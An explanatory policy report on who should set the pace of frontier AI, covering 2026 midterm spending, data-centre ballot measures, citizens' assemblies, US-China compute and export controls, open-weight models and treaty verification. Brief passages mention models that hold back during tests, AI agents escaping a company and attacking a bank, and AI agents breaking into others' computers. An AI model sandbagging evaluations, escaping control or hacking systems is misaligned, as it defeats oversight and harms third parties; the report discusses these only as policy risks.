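| Known backers | The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each), OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna | Anthropic, Amodei ($1 million) |

According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), Anthropic gave millions of dollars to a nonprofit associated with Public First on the condition that none of it be spent on elections. Both networks have one arm for each party. AI companies or their leaders helped fund both, and neither was a movement of ordinary voters.

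Most of the money went into primaries, including more than $21 million into the Democratic primary for New York's 12th District. Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, while Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future did not replace Bores with an opponent of regulation.

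After that, the networks mostly avoided close contests. Sledge found that by late October only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Their largest spending in such a race was $4.8 million for the Republican senator Darline Graham in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". Public First described the results as a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation, but Stan reports that most Republicans backed by either network lost in the closest races.

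Win rates are a poor guide to what such money achieves. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, Molly White (2026) examined Fairshake, a cryptocurrency network with methods similar to those of the AI networks, which claimed to have backed the winner about 92 percent of the time. White found that it won all 74 races where its candidate was already the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Spending on safe seats raises the win rate and earns goodwill from people who will be in Congress anyway. Election results also wouldn't show whether the spending deters legislation, though a legislator may avoid writing an AI bill after watching a network spend $8 million against someone who did.

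The election losses don't prove that voters were punishing the industry for AI. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) rated every member of Congress on AI policy and found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost were "boosters". But Republicans were much friendlier to data centres than Democrats, and it was a bad year for Republicans. If 85 percent of all House Republicans were boosters, we would expect about 13 of the 15 losers to be boosters even if no voter cared about AI. A better test would compare boosters with sceptics from the same party in similar districts.

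Still, candidates evidently believed the subject could win votes. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown called his opponent "the face of data centers" and won a Senate seat. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) describes similar campaigns in Texas. Senator-elect James Talarico wants to end data centres' sales tax exemption, whose cost is approaching a projected $3.3 billion. Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa had called for a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions. These promises concern buildings, power and taxes. They might slow AI by making compute scarcer, but none limits what developers do with the compute they have.

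Even a policy with a clear public mandate could take years to become law, because the president can veto bills and voters don't choose the next president until November 2028.

### Ballot measures

A ballot measure lets voters decide one question directly. On 3 November, voters in ten states voted on 41 local measures about data centres and went against the data centres in all but one (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). (Giella's count for the midterms was 46 of 47.) Ohio had 21 of the 41 measures. Four Ohio communities, including Defiance and Sunbury, banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, and five others, including Granville and Piqua, banned them outright. Some measures elsewhere were only advisory.

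Voters worried mainly about water, electricity, land and noise. People can have all these worries and still be happy with the pace of AI, and a developer can respond to a local ban by building in the next county. In his June essay, however, Amodei called the hostility largely an outlet for wider economic anxieties about AI, and argued that those anxieties need direct public discussion. If he is right, the votes were partly about AI itself, but the ballot wording gave people no way to show it.

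The United States has no national ballot initiatives, but a vote on the pace of AI is legally possible at state level. Californians can put a law on the ballot with signatures equal to 5 percent of the votes cast in the last election for governor, or about 547,000 in the 2026 cycle. Such measures normally appear only at November general elections, so the next chance is in November 2028. That is a year and a half after May 2027, Kokotajlo's median forecast for when AI will match the best human AI researchers.

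A law passed by ballot initiative is hard to correct. In California, the legislature generally needs another public vote to amend it, unless the measure allows amendment without one. If voters approved a limit on models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and developers learned to build dangerous models with fewer, the limit could stay in force for years with little effect. A better measure would state the aim and let an agency adjust the figures.

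Money can matter more in these votes than it did in the congressional races. In 2020, Uber, Lyft and other companies spent over $200 million on a California measure that let them keep treating drivers as contractors. Their opponents spent about a tenth as much, and the companies won with nearly 59 percent of the vote. That campaign cost more than twice what the AI super PACs spent in 2026.

### What assemblies have done

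A deliberative assembly gives a small group the time that most voters don't have. Organisers draw people by lot, adjust the group to match the population in such things as age, sex and region, and let members question experts before they make recommendations. Two assemblies in 2024 dealt with AI, and two earlier ones on other subjects show what can happen to the results:

| Assembly | Members | Length | What followed |
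|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan, 2024, on scam adverts made with AI | About 450 | One day online | A law that July made large platforms verify their advertisers |
| Belgium, 2024, on AI in Europe | 60 | Three weekends | A report on the EU's future priorities |
| France, 2019–2020, on climate | 150 | Seven weekends | The government adopted some of 149 proposals and weakened or rejected many |
| Ireland, 2016–2017, on abortion | 99 and a judge as chair | Five weekends | A referendum that changed the constitution |

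Belgium held its panel between February and April 2024, while it was chairing meetings of EU governments. The EU's governments and parliament had already settled the content of the AI Act in December 2023, so the panel met too late to affect the most important AI law in Europe. The panel's recommendations were also broad, such as keeping people in control of AI and teaching the public about it, which makes them easy for a government to accept without changing anything.

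Taiwan's digital ministry consulted the public on how far it could go in regulating platforms, after fake adverts used celebrities' faces to defraud people. It sent text messages to 200,000 randomly selected numbers, chose about 450 of the people who volunteered, and had them discuss proposals in small groups by video. The law followed within four months. This is the best evidence that an assembly on AI can lead to binding rules quickly, though the ministry already wanted to act and few people defend scam adverts. A limit on AI research would face much stronger opposition.

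President Macron of France had promised to pass on the climate assembly's proposals "without a filter". In 2021, its members gave the government's response an average grade of 3.3 out of 10. The Irish assembly did better because the public made the final decision. In that assembly, 64 percent of members recommended allowing abortion without restriction as to reasons, and the following year 66 percent of voters agreed to remove the constitutional ban. The similar figures suggest that the members' views had stayed close to the public's.

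A deliberative poll measures how much participants change their minds through discussion. Between 1996 and 1998, electricity companies in Texas held eight such polls on how to meet future demand. On average, the share of participants willing to pay more for renewable energy rose from 52 to 84 percent after they discussed the choices with experts and each other. The companies then invested heavily in wind power. A deliberative poll on the pace of AI could show what people would accept in exchange for a slowdown once they had heard the arguments, which the AP-NORC question leaves out. Deliberation could lower the 64 percent figure just as well as raise it.

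Small assemblies also give imprecise results. If 35 members of a 60-person panel (58 percent) vote for a slowdown, the margin of error is about 13 points, so another panel drawn the same way could easily vote against it. With 450 members, the margin is under 5 points. People who agree to give up their weekends may also differ from those who refuse, in ways that matching for age and region doesn't correct.

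### A global assembly

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang call for a citizens' assembly that represents all of humanity and is independent of both developers and governments. Landemore is a political scientist at Yale, and Tang was digital minister of Taiwan when it held its assembly.

Landemore and Tang argue that developers are in a stag hunt, where each would gladly slow down if it could trust the others to do the same. The US and Chinese governments are in a second one, and fear of losing it gives companies an excuse not to slow down in the first. Each side needs a way to check the others and a witness that all of them believe. Evaluators can do the checking, but Landemore and Tang don't think evaluators can be the witness as long as developers hire them and set the risk thresholds they apply.

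An assembly of randomly chosen people from many countries could set the thresholds for acceptable risk, so that no developer could be accused of setting its own. The assembly would still depend on evaluators to find out whether a developer met them, so a government that distrusted the evaluators would have little reason to trust the assembly.

A precedent for the format is the 2021 Global Assembly on climate, in which 100 people chosen by lottery from around the world presented a declaration at that year's UN climate conference. The negotiating governments had no duty to act on it. To have more power, an assembly on AI would need at least a few governments or developers to promise beforehand that they would follow its decision or give a public reason for refusing.

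### Who would decide under the companies' proposals

OpenAI wrote in its June blueprint that choices about the pace of AI should be made "through democratic processes" and not left to any one company. Amodei wrote in September that pacing would give the public time to deliberate, and that "society must have a say in how this technology is used", which is a narrower matter than how fast it improves.

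The blueprint would give the public information but few decisions to make. CAISI would study how fast AI is improving and report to policymakers, who could then act. Developers would have to publish CAISI's findings and explain how they responded. But CAISI couldn't stop a release. The blueprint also proposes no limit on the pace of development for Congress to adopt, though voters could still elect a Congress that would pass one.

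The blueprint would reduce the public's power in one respect. It calls for Congress to override state laws on the same frontier safety risks, which would probably rule out both SB 27 and a state ballot measure on the pace of AI. States would keep their authority over electricity and the environment, so residents of a town could vote to keep out a data centre because it uses too much water, but their state's voters couldn't limit how fast a developer improves its models. OpenAI could fairly reply that Californians shouldn't set the pace for the whole country.

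On 30 November, Altman and Brockman went further in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, calling for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Such a limit would matter even more than a limit on speed, so it is important who sets it. Brockman is one of the largest donors to Leading the Future, which spent millions to defeat a legislator who had written a state AI law. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

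Amodei's proposals would let elected governments block a dangerous model and limit the use of AI in AI research. States could usually go further than Congress, so a state ballot measure would be possible. But Amodei describes the second step of his plan as governments and industry working together to govern the pace of development. His three steps define roles for evaluators, companies and officials, while ordinary people have only their vote. Neither he nor OpenAI has proposed letting the public decide the pace directly, such as through a referendum or an assembly whose result a government must follow.

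### Objections to public control

Many people doubt that the public could decide well on the pace of AI development, because the subject is technical. Few voters could say whether a 15 percent compute cap is better than a 60-day waiting period. Supporters of citizens' assemblies answer that the public should set the goals and experts should choose the means. For example, experts might tell an assembly that a year's delay would reduce the chance of a catastrophe from 5 to 4 percent, and ask whether that is worth waiting a year longer for new medicines. Members would need to understand the possible gains and losses, but not how computation is measured.

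This division works less well when the experts disagree about the facts. Suppose the members decide that a year's delay is worth it if it reduces the risk by at least one percentage point. If some experts expect a reduction of five points and others a tenth of a point, officials still have to decide which experts to believe. Such a disagreement would probably arise, since Lifland and Amodei disagree about how long safety research will take. The assembly would still have helped by separating the dispute about values from the dispute about evidence.

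Speed is a more serious problem. Amodei points out that Congress can take several years to act, and that in that time AI could go from a toy to what he calls a country of geniuses in a data centre. An assembly that takes six months to recruit and another three to deliberate could easily finish after two new generations of models have been released.

A standing panel would avoid the recruitment delay. The German-speaking community of Belgium has had one since 2019. A council of 24 people who have served on earlier assemblies picks the subjects and calls a new assembly for each, and the regional parliament has to debate the recommendations and explain any refusal. For AI, a government could appoint 90 people for 18 months and replace 30 of them every six months, so that 60 members always had at least six months' experience. The panel could also set conditions in advance, such as a tighter compute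 cap if evaluators find that AI research has tripled in speed, so that officials could act on the day of the finding.

Panel members who serve longer know more about AI, but they are easier for lobbyists to find. Randomly chosen members don't need campaign donations, which are super PACs' main means of influencing legislators. Companies could still influence members through the experts and documents the panel relies on, especially because developers know the most about their own models. Organisers can reduce this influence by letting critics choose some of the experts and by publishing every contact between members and companies. Lobbyists can also wait until the panel has finished and then lobby the government, as French industries did after the climate assembly.

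Public comment is vulnerable to mass fake submissions. When the US communications regulator proposed repealing its net neutrality rules in 2017, it received about 22 million comments. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. Broadband companies had paid for a campaign that produced 8.5 million of them supporting repeal, and one college student had submitted over 7 million opposing it. Many of the fakes were easy to spot because they shared the same text. A language model can now write each one differently, so agencies have more reason to weigh arguments instead of counting comments.

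The hardest objection is that people outside the United States have little say over models that affect them. A model trained in California could replace a worker in Manila or help somebody attack a hospital in Nairobi, and people in those cities can't vote on the American laws that govern it. Europeans have some influence because the EU can restrict models sold there, but people in countries with small markets have almost none.

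A global assembly would give people in places such as Manila and Nairobi a voice, but powerful countries might refuse to be bound by it. If it had 1,000 members and represented every person equally, about 40 would be American, and more than 300 would come from India and China. Congress is very unlikely to let such a body decide how fast American companies may develop AI. It might accept an assembly that sets a worldwide goal, such as a maximum level of risk, and lets each government choose how to meet it. People in Manila and Nairobi would then help set the standard, but they would still depend on the US government to enforce it.

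## Developers outside the arrangement: China and open-weight models

Congress can decide how fast American companies develop AI, but not how fast Chinese companies do. If it made the leading American developers work at half speed for two years, Chinese developers, who wouldn't be bound by the limit, could overtake them. The United States would then have given up an economic and military advantage without making anyone safer, because dangerous models would still be built, perhaps by less careful developers. And if AI soon does most of the work of improving AI, a country that falls behind at that point may never catch up.

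This objection applies differently to three groups. Chinese companies could take the lead. Developers of open-weight models, in any country, can make a dangerous ability available to everyone, even if they never lead. Companies subject to limits could escape them by moving abroad.

### How much of its lead the United States can spend

American developers are six to nine months ahead of Chinese ones, according to Dan Wang's November 2026 article *America and China* in Freedom Frequency. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) also puts the possible gap at up to nine months. A long slowdown could easily erase that lead.

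*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), an essay published by Forethought in October, argues that this is the wrong lead to worry about. Parrack assumes that slowing down makes sense for safety and considers only whether it would damage US national security. He concludes that the US has room to slow down because its main advantage is its AI compute, about nine times China's, which China would need years to match.

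More compute lets a developer run more experiments at once and use more AI models as researchers. Parrack estimates that one leading American developer has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart. Research doesn't speed up in proportion to compute, so the American developer's research might be about 1.9 times as fast if both had equally capable models. An American company that had used part of its lead to work on safety could keep up with its rival while using only a fraction of its compute for research.

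Compute also determines how much AI a country can use once it has a good model. Suppose China has 1 unit of compute and the United States has 9. If each country spends half a unit on research, China has half a unit left to run its models and the United States has 8.5, or 17 times as much. Parrack argues that the US could field several AI defenders for every Chinese AI attacker, even if the two countries' models were equally good.

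A lead in models is easier to lose, because a thief who copies a model's weights can quickly eliminate it, though the thief would still lack the data centres needed to run millions of copies. Parrack notes that the developers are not on track to protect their models from a foreign state, and thinks slowing down would also give them time to improve security.

Parrack also suggests that a steadier pace might be no slower overall, since accidents, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. This argument is less convincing, because OpenAI's pauses stopped some of its work for a while, whereas a cap would slow research at every developer for as long as it lasted.

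### Checking the estimate

Other estimates of the compute advantage range from about six to ten times. Wang gives roughly seven. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) put the American share of capacity at 77 percent and the Chinese share at 12, a ratio of 6.4. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* gives ten. Parrack's nine is towards the high end, but the argument also holds with a ratio of six, which would still leave the United States with 11 times as much compute as China for running models in the example above.

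The ratio could change a lot by 2030. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms. Its forecasts depend on how strictly Washington controls exports of chips and on how many chips China can make:

| US policy | Ratio in 2027 | Ratio in 2030 if Chinese chipmaking grows slowly | Ratio in 2030 if it grows quickly |
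|---|---|---|---|
| Let Chinese firms rent American compute through large US cloud companies | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strictly enforce controls on chips, smuggling and rental | 12 | 17 | 5 |

The United States stays ahead in every case, but a three-to-one advantage would leave much less room for a slowdown than a nine-to-one advantage.

### Three ways the argument could fail

One of the three objections Parrack considers is that China might pool its compute while American companies stay separate. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that national totals matter less than whether China can concentrate enough chips in one company to match the best American models. This is a serious problem for the 3.5-to-1 comparison. If the Chinese company in that comparison has a quarter of China's compute, its American rival has only 88 percent as much compute as all of China,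 so a pooled Chinese project would have more. But pooling wouldn't give China any more chips for running models, so the American advantage there would remain. CSIS also expects a single frontier model to need millions of chips by 2030 if current trends continue, which would make it harder for China to keep up by pooling.

Another objection is that export controls might fail during a slowdown. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate in *No Red Flags* that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total have already reached China. That is around a million chips, at about 1.5 kilowatts each including cooling and networking. If restricted chips keep reaching China and it makes more of its own, a slowdown will be riskier in 2030 than in 2027, which is a reason to slow down early if the United States is going to do so at all.

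The United States might also slow down too much by accident and find that China has passed it. If American research can go 1.9 times as fast as China's, developers starting level with China could rebuild an eight-month lead in about nine months. They would need to notice in time, though, which could be hard because Chinese companies may have better models than the ones they release. Catching up would also be much harder if AI had begun to improve itself so quickly that a small lead kept growing. Rhodium Group considers whether this will happen to be the fundamental question in the dispute.

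How strict a limit the United States can adopt without falling behind depends on how much computing power each side has for research. Suppose an American developer has a million chips, its Chinese counterpart has 286,000, and both use 64 percent for research. Capping the American company's research at 15 percent of its chips would leave it with 150,000 research chips, fewer than the Chinese company's 183,000. A cap of just over 18 percent would make them equal, and the American company would keep whatever lead it already had. Parrack's argument therefore supports a moderate cap much better than a very strict one.

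### Whether slowing America slows China

The discussion so far has assumed that China continues at full speed while America slows down. The AI Futures Project thinks that is unrealistic. Lifland and colleagues argued in August that Chinese companies would slow down too, because they learn from American models. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on the answers of a better one, so weaker American models would give Chinese companies less to learn from. Anyone who stole American models or methods would also gain less from them.

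Suppose the United States is eight months ahead and works at half speed for a year. If China is unaffected, it makes 12 months of progress while the United States makes six, and the lead shrinks to two months. If China slows to three-quarters speed because it has less to copy, it makes nine months of progress, and the lead shrinks to five months. At these speeds, China would take 32 months from the start of the slowdown to catch up, instead of 16.

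Nobody has measured how much Chinese progress depends on copying, and the dependence may be shrinking. Parekh writes that Chinese companies stayed close behind by using smuggled chips, chips rented abroad and the outputs of American models. In November 2026, Washington and the American developers moved to block all three. If they succeed, China will develop more slowly, but an American slowdown would hurt it less.

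Even 32 months would fall well short of the many years Lifland wants for safety research, so he thinks an international deal is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race anyway, American developers would resume, but only as fast as needed to stay ahead. A government that wanted to catch up could exploit this plan by dragging out the talks while the Americans were paused.

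### Domestic limits with export controls

Amodei rejects a pause but would limit American developers, seek an understanding with China on safety, and keep the export controls. The controls make the rest of his plan feasible, since slowing China gives American developers more time. Lifland's main complaint is that Amodei seems to think domestic limits could make the risk very small with little international coordination.

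Anthropic argues that a strong American lead would also make safety talks with China more likely to succeed. The academics Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib argued almost the reverse in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (2025), after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model early that year. They imagine a ten-mile race in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish should run, but two runners at the starting line should agree to call off the race, because each has a good chance of dying.

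Their argument explains why a country that is far ahead might refuse a deal, but it assumes that winning is safe for the winner. If the main danger is losing control of the AI, even a country close to winning has a reason to stop. Anthropic's argument also has a gap, because a US lead may persuade China to negotiate, but China could also conclude that the United States wants talks only to protect its position.

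The dispute also depends on how much a lead in AI matters. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when energy, manufacturing and alliances also matter. China and the United States may also be competing for different things. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers pursuing other kinds of progress, partly because they lack resources and partly because of government policy.

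The Trump administration wants controls on China without new limits at home. After meeting President Xi Jinping in September, Trump said he would leave the regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is" (Mills, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC in November that keeping the technological lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using to break into computers (Reuters, carried by AsiaOne as *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That is a good reason for defenders to have better models than attackers, but a weaker reason to improve the models as fast as possible, because American AI agents have also broken into other people's computers.

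Washington has restricted China's access to advanced chips since October 2022. In November 2026 it closed a large gap, which had let Chinese companies rent chips in other countries that they couldn't import. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the controls, explained that the new rule should stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the limits on shipments (BIS (2026)). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the main changes:

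- Suppliers need a licence for advanced chips if they know a data centre will use them to provide significant compute to companies based in China. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 of Nvidia's H200 chips.
- Data centres that already serve such companies have 90 days to get a licence.
- Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now generally need a licence too, with an exception for qualifying US-based companies.

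China can still buy the H200 under licence. Bessent told CNBC that China had ordered few because it was trying to build its own chips, and that it was probably many years behind.

Jensen Huang of Nvidia and others argue that tighter controls speed up China's effort to make its own chips and give up a chance to keep China dependent on American technology. Nvidia also profits from selling the chips. In Rhodium Group's forecasts, strict controls give the United States a larger advantage whether Chinese chipmaking grows quickly or slowly. But if the controls caused it to grow quickly instead of slowly, the American advantage in 2030 would be five to one with or without them. The case for controls therefore depends on how much they speed up China's chipmaking.

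### Open-weight models

Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, its developer can't take it back, monitor how they use it, cut off a criminal or install a better filter. Users can also train the model further to remove its safeguards. A rule that makes companies monitor their customers therefore does little about models that people run themselves.

Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and they are probably about six to nine months behind the leading American ones. If American developers restrict a dangerous ability and an open-weight developer doesn't, anyone may be able to download a model that has it within a year. Running such a model takes far less hardware than training it. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fits on a single server with eight H200 chips, which a criminal group could afford to rent.

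Governments can require domestic open-weight developers to pass tests before releasing a model. Testers would have to assume that attackers will remove the safeguards, so some models would fail even though they could pass if the developer kept control of them. Foreign models are harder to regulate, but many of them depend on American infrastructure. Bresnick (2026) argues in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that America's advantage in chips and cloud services also helps Chinese models spread. The US government could prohibit American cloud companies from offering models that fail a test. That would reduce ordinary commercial use, but people who had already downloaded a model could still run it.

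A ban on open weights would have serious disadvantages. Open models let independent researchers study how AI works, let businesses avoid depending on one supplier, and give poorer countries access to AI they could not afford to build. A ban would also remove some of the leading companies' cheapest competitors. Tests for a few catastrophic abilities would preserve most of these benefits, since most open models would pass.

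### Companies that move abroad

A company cannot always escape a law by moving its head office. The EU's AI Act covers any company that offers its models in Europe, wherever it trains them. The United States could likewise apply its limits to every developer that sells to Americans, so a company that moved abroad to escape them would also have to give up its American customers.

A US developer that moved its headquarters to Singapore would also need chips, and under the November rule it could lose the exception for US-based companies and need licences for its hardware. There is no equivalent rule for models. In the same document, the government rescinded a category that would have required licences for exporting some model weights. That category never applied to published weights, and officials had announced in May 2025 that they would not enforce the rule it belonged to.

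A developer could avoid one state's rules more easily than federal rules. It could move its research from California to Texas without losing its American chips or most of its staff, and California would have a harder time than Congress regulating what it did there.

### What an agreement with China would have to verify

Under an agreement with China to slow down, each government would need to know whether the other has undeclared data centres, what it is doing with the declared ones, and whether its models, including unreleased ones, are as capable as it claims. Spies can find out some of this, but each government would also want evidence it could show the other.

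| Method | What it could reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and electricity records | Large undeclared data centres | Small or disguised sites |
| Tracking chips from the factory | How many chips each side has | Smuggled chips and those sold before tracking began |
| Inspectors and records of computing jobs | Whether a site trains models or serves customers | False records, and inspectors who learn trade secrets |
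| Devices on or near the chips that log their work | The same, without constant visits | Tampering, and distrust of the other side's devices |
| Joint tests of models | What the models can do | Hidden models, and models that hold back during tests |

Large AI data centers are hard to hide. At 1.5 kilowatts each, 100,000 chips draw 150 megawatts, about as much as 125,000 American homes. But 5,000 chips draw only 7.5 megawatts, so a site that size could pass for an ordinary factory. Goldstein and Salib argue that the most powerful systems will need large facilities. That makes verification easier for now, but better training methods could eventually allow a small site to produce a dangerous system.

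Finding out what a declared site is doing may be harder. Reinforcement learning, for example, can look much like serving customers, because the model produces huge numbers of answers in both cases. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips regularly save a fingerprint of the model they are training, so inspectors could later repeat part of the training and check that it matched the developer's account. Inspectors would need access to some of the developer's most valuable secrets, unless both sides trusted a machine to do the checking.

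Goldstein and Salib point to New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear weapons. It allowed up to 18 on-site inspections a year and required the two countries to exchange data about their forces. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. Warheads are also easier to count than research projects. Goldstein and Salib suggest a jointly run US-Chinese laboratory that stays at the frontier, so neither government would have to know about every smaller model. But if either side secretly built a better model, the arrangement would no longer reassure the other.

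### What governments have agreed so far

The existing agreements need little verification because they limit very little. After a summit in Washington, the American and Chinese governments announced on 26 September 2026 that they would set up a channel for handling AI incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). They also started a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

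Bessent wants each side to be able to warn the other promptly when one of its models causes a serious incident. By 17 November, neither government had publicly explained who would staff the warning channel or what would follow a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The channel would also depend on each side's willingness to answer. China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. Still, if AI agents escaped from an American company and attacked a Chinese bank, a quick warning could stop Beijing from mistaking an accident for an act of war.

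Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the new export rule took effect. They agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI. Bessent described the agreement once as covering "any military decisions" and once as covering "major military actions", which would exclude many smaller ones. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that disputes over chips and export controls remained. The two leaders are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

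On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham's office announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a broader agreement, the "Manchester Compact", on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The United States and China both belong to the G20, but its declarations aren't binding. Both countries also signed a declaration on AI risks at Britain's first AI summit in 2023, and they kept competing afterwards. The compact would do more if it defined a serious incident, because the hotline needs that definition too.

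### Limits that work without outsiders

Some measures reduce risk whatever China does and even if no outside developer joins the arrangement. Better security makes models harder to steal, which also helps preserve the American lead. Closer monitoring of agents makes attacks like the one on Hugging Face less likely, because that attack came from a developer's own tests. Neither measure has to slow a company much.

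Blocking the release of a dangerous model mostly delays the danger. If an American model could help someone make a pathogen, withholding it might give governments six to nine months to stockpile vaccines and screen orders for synthetic DNA before an open-weight model could offer the same help. If governments did nothing in those months, the public would be in nearly the same danger afterwards. If the risk were cyberattacks, defenders with early access to the model could use the time to fix software flaws.

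Compute caps and waiting periods can work for as long as the American lead and compute advantage last, and for longer if China slows down too. A permanent ceiling on capabilities can't work because China or an open-weight developer would eventually pass it. American companies would then have to choose between breaking the ceiling and letting someone else build the more dangerous model.
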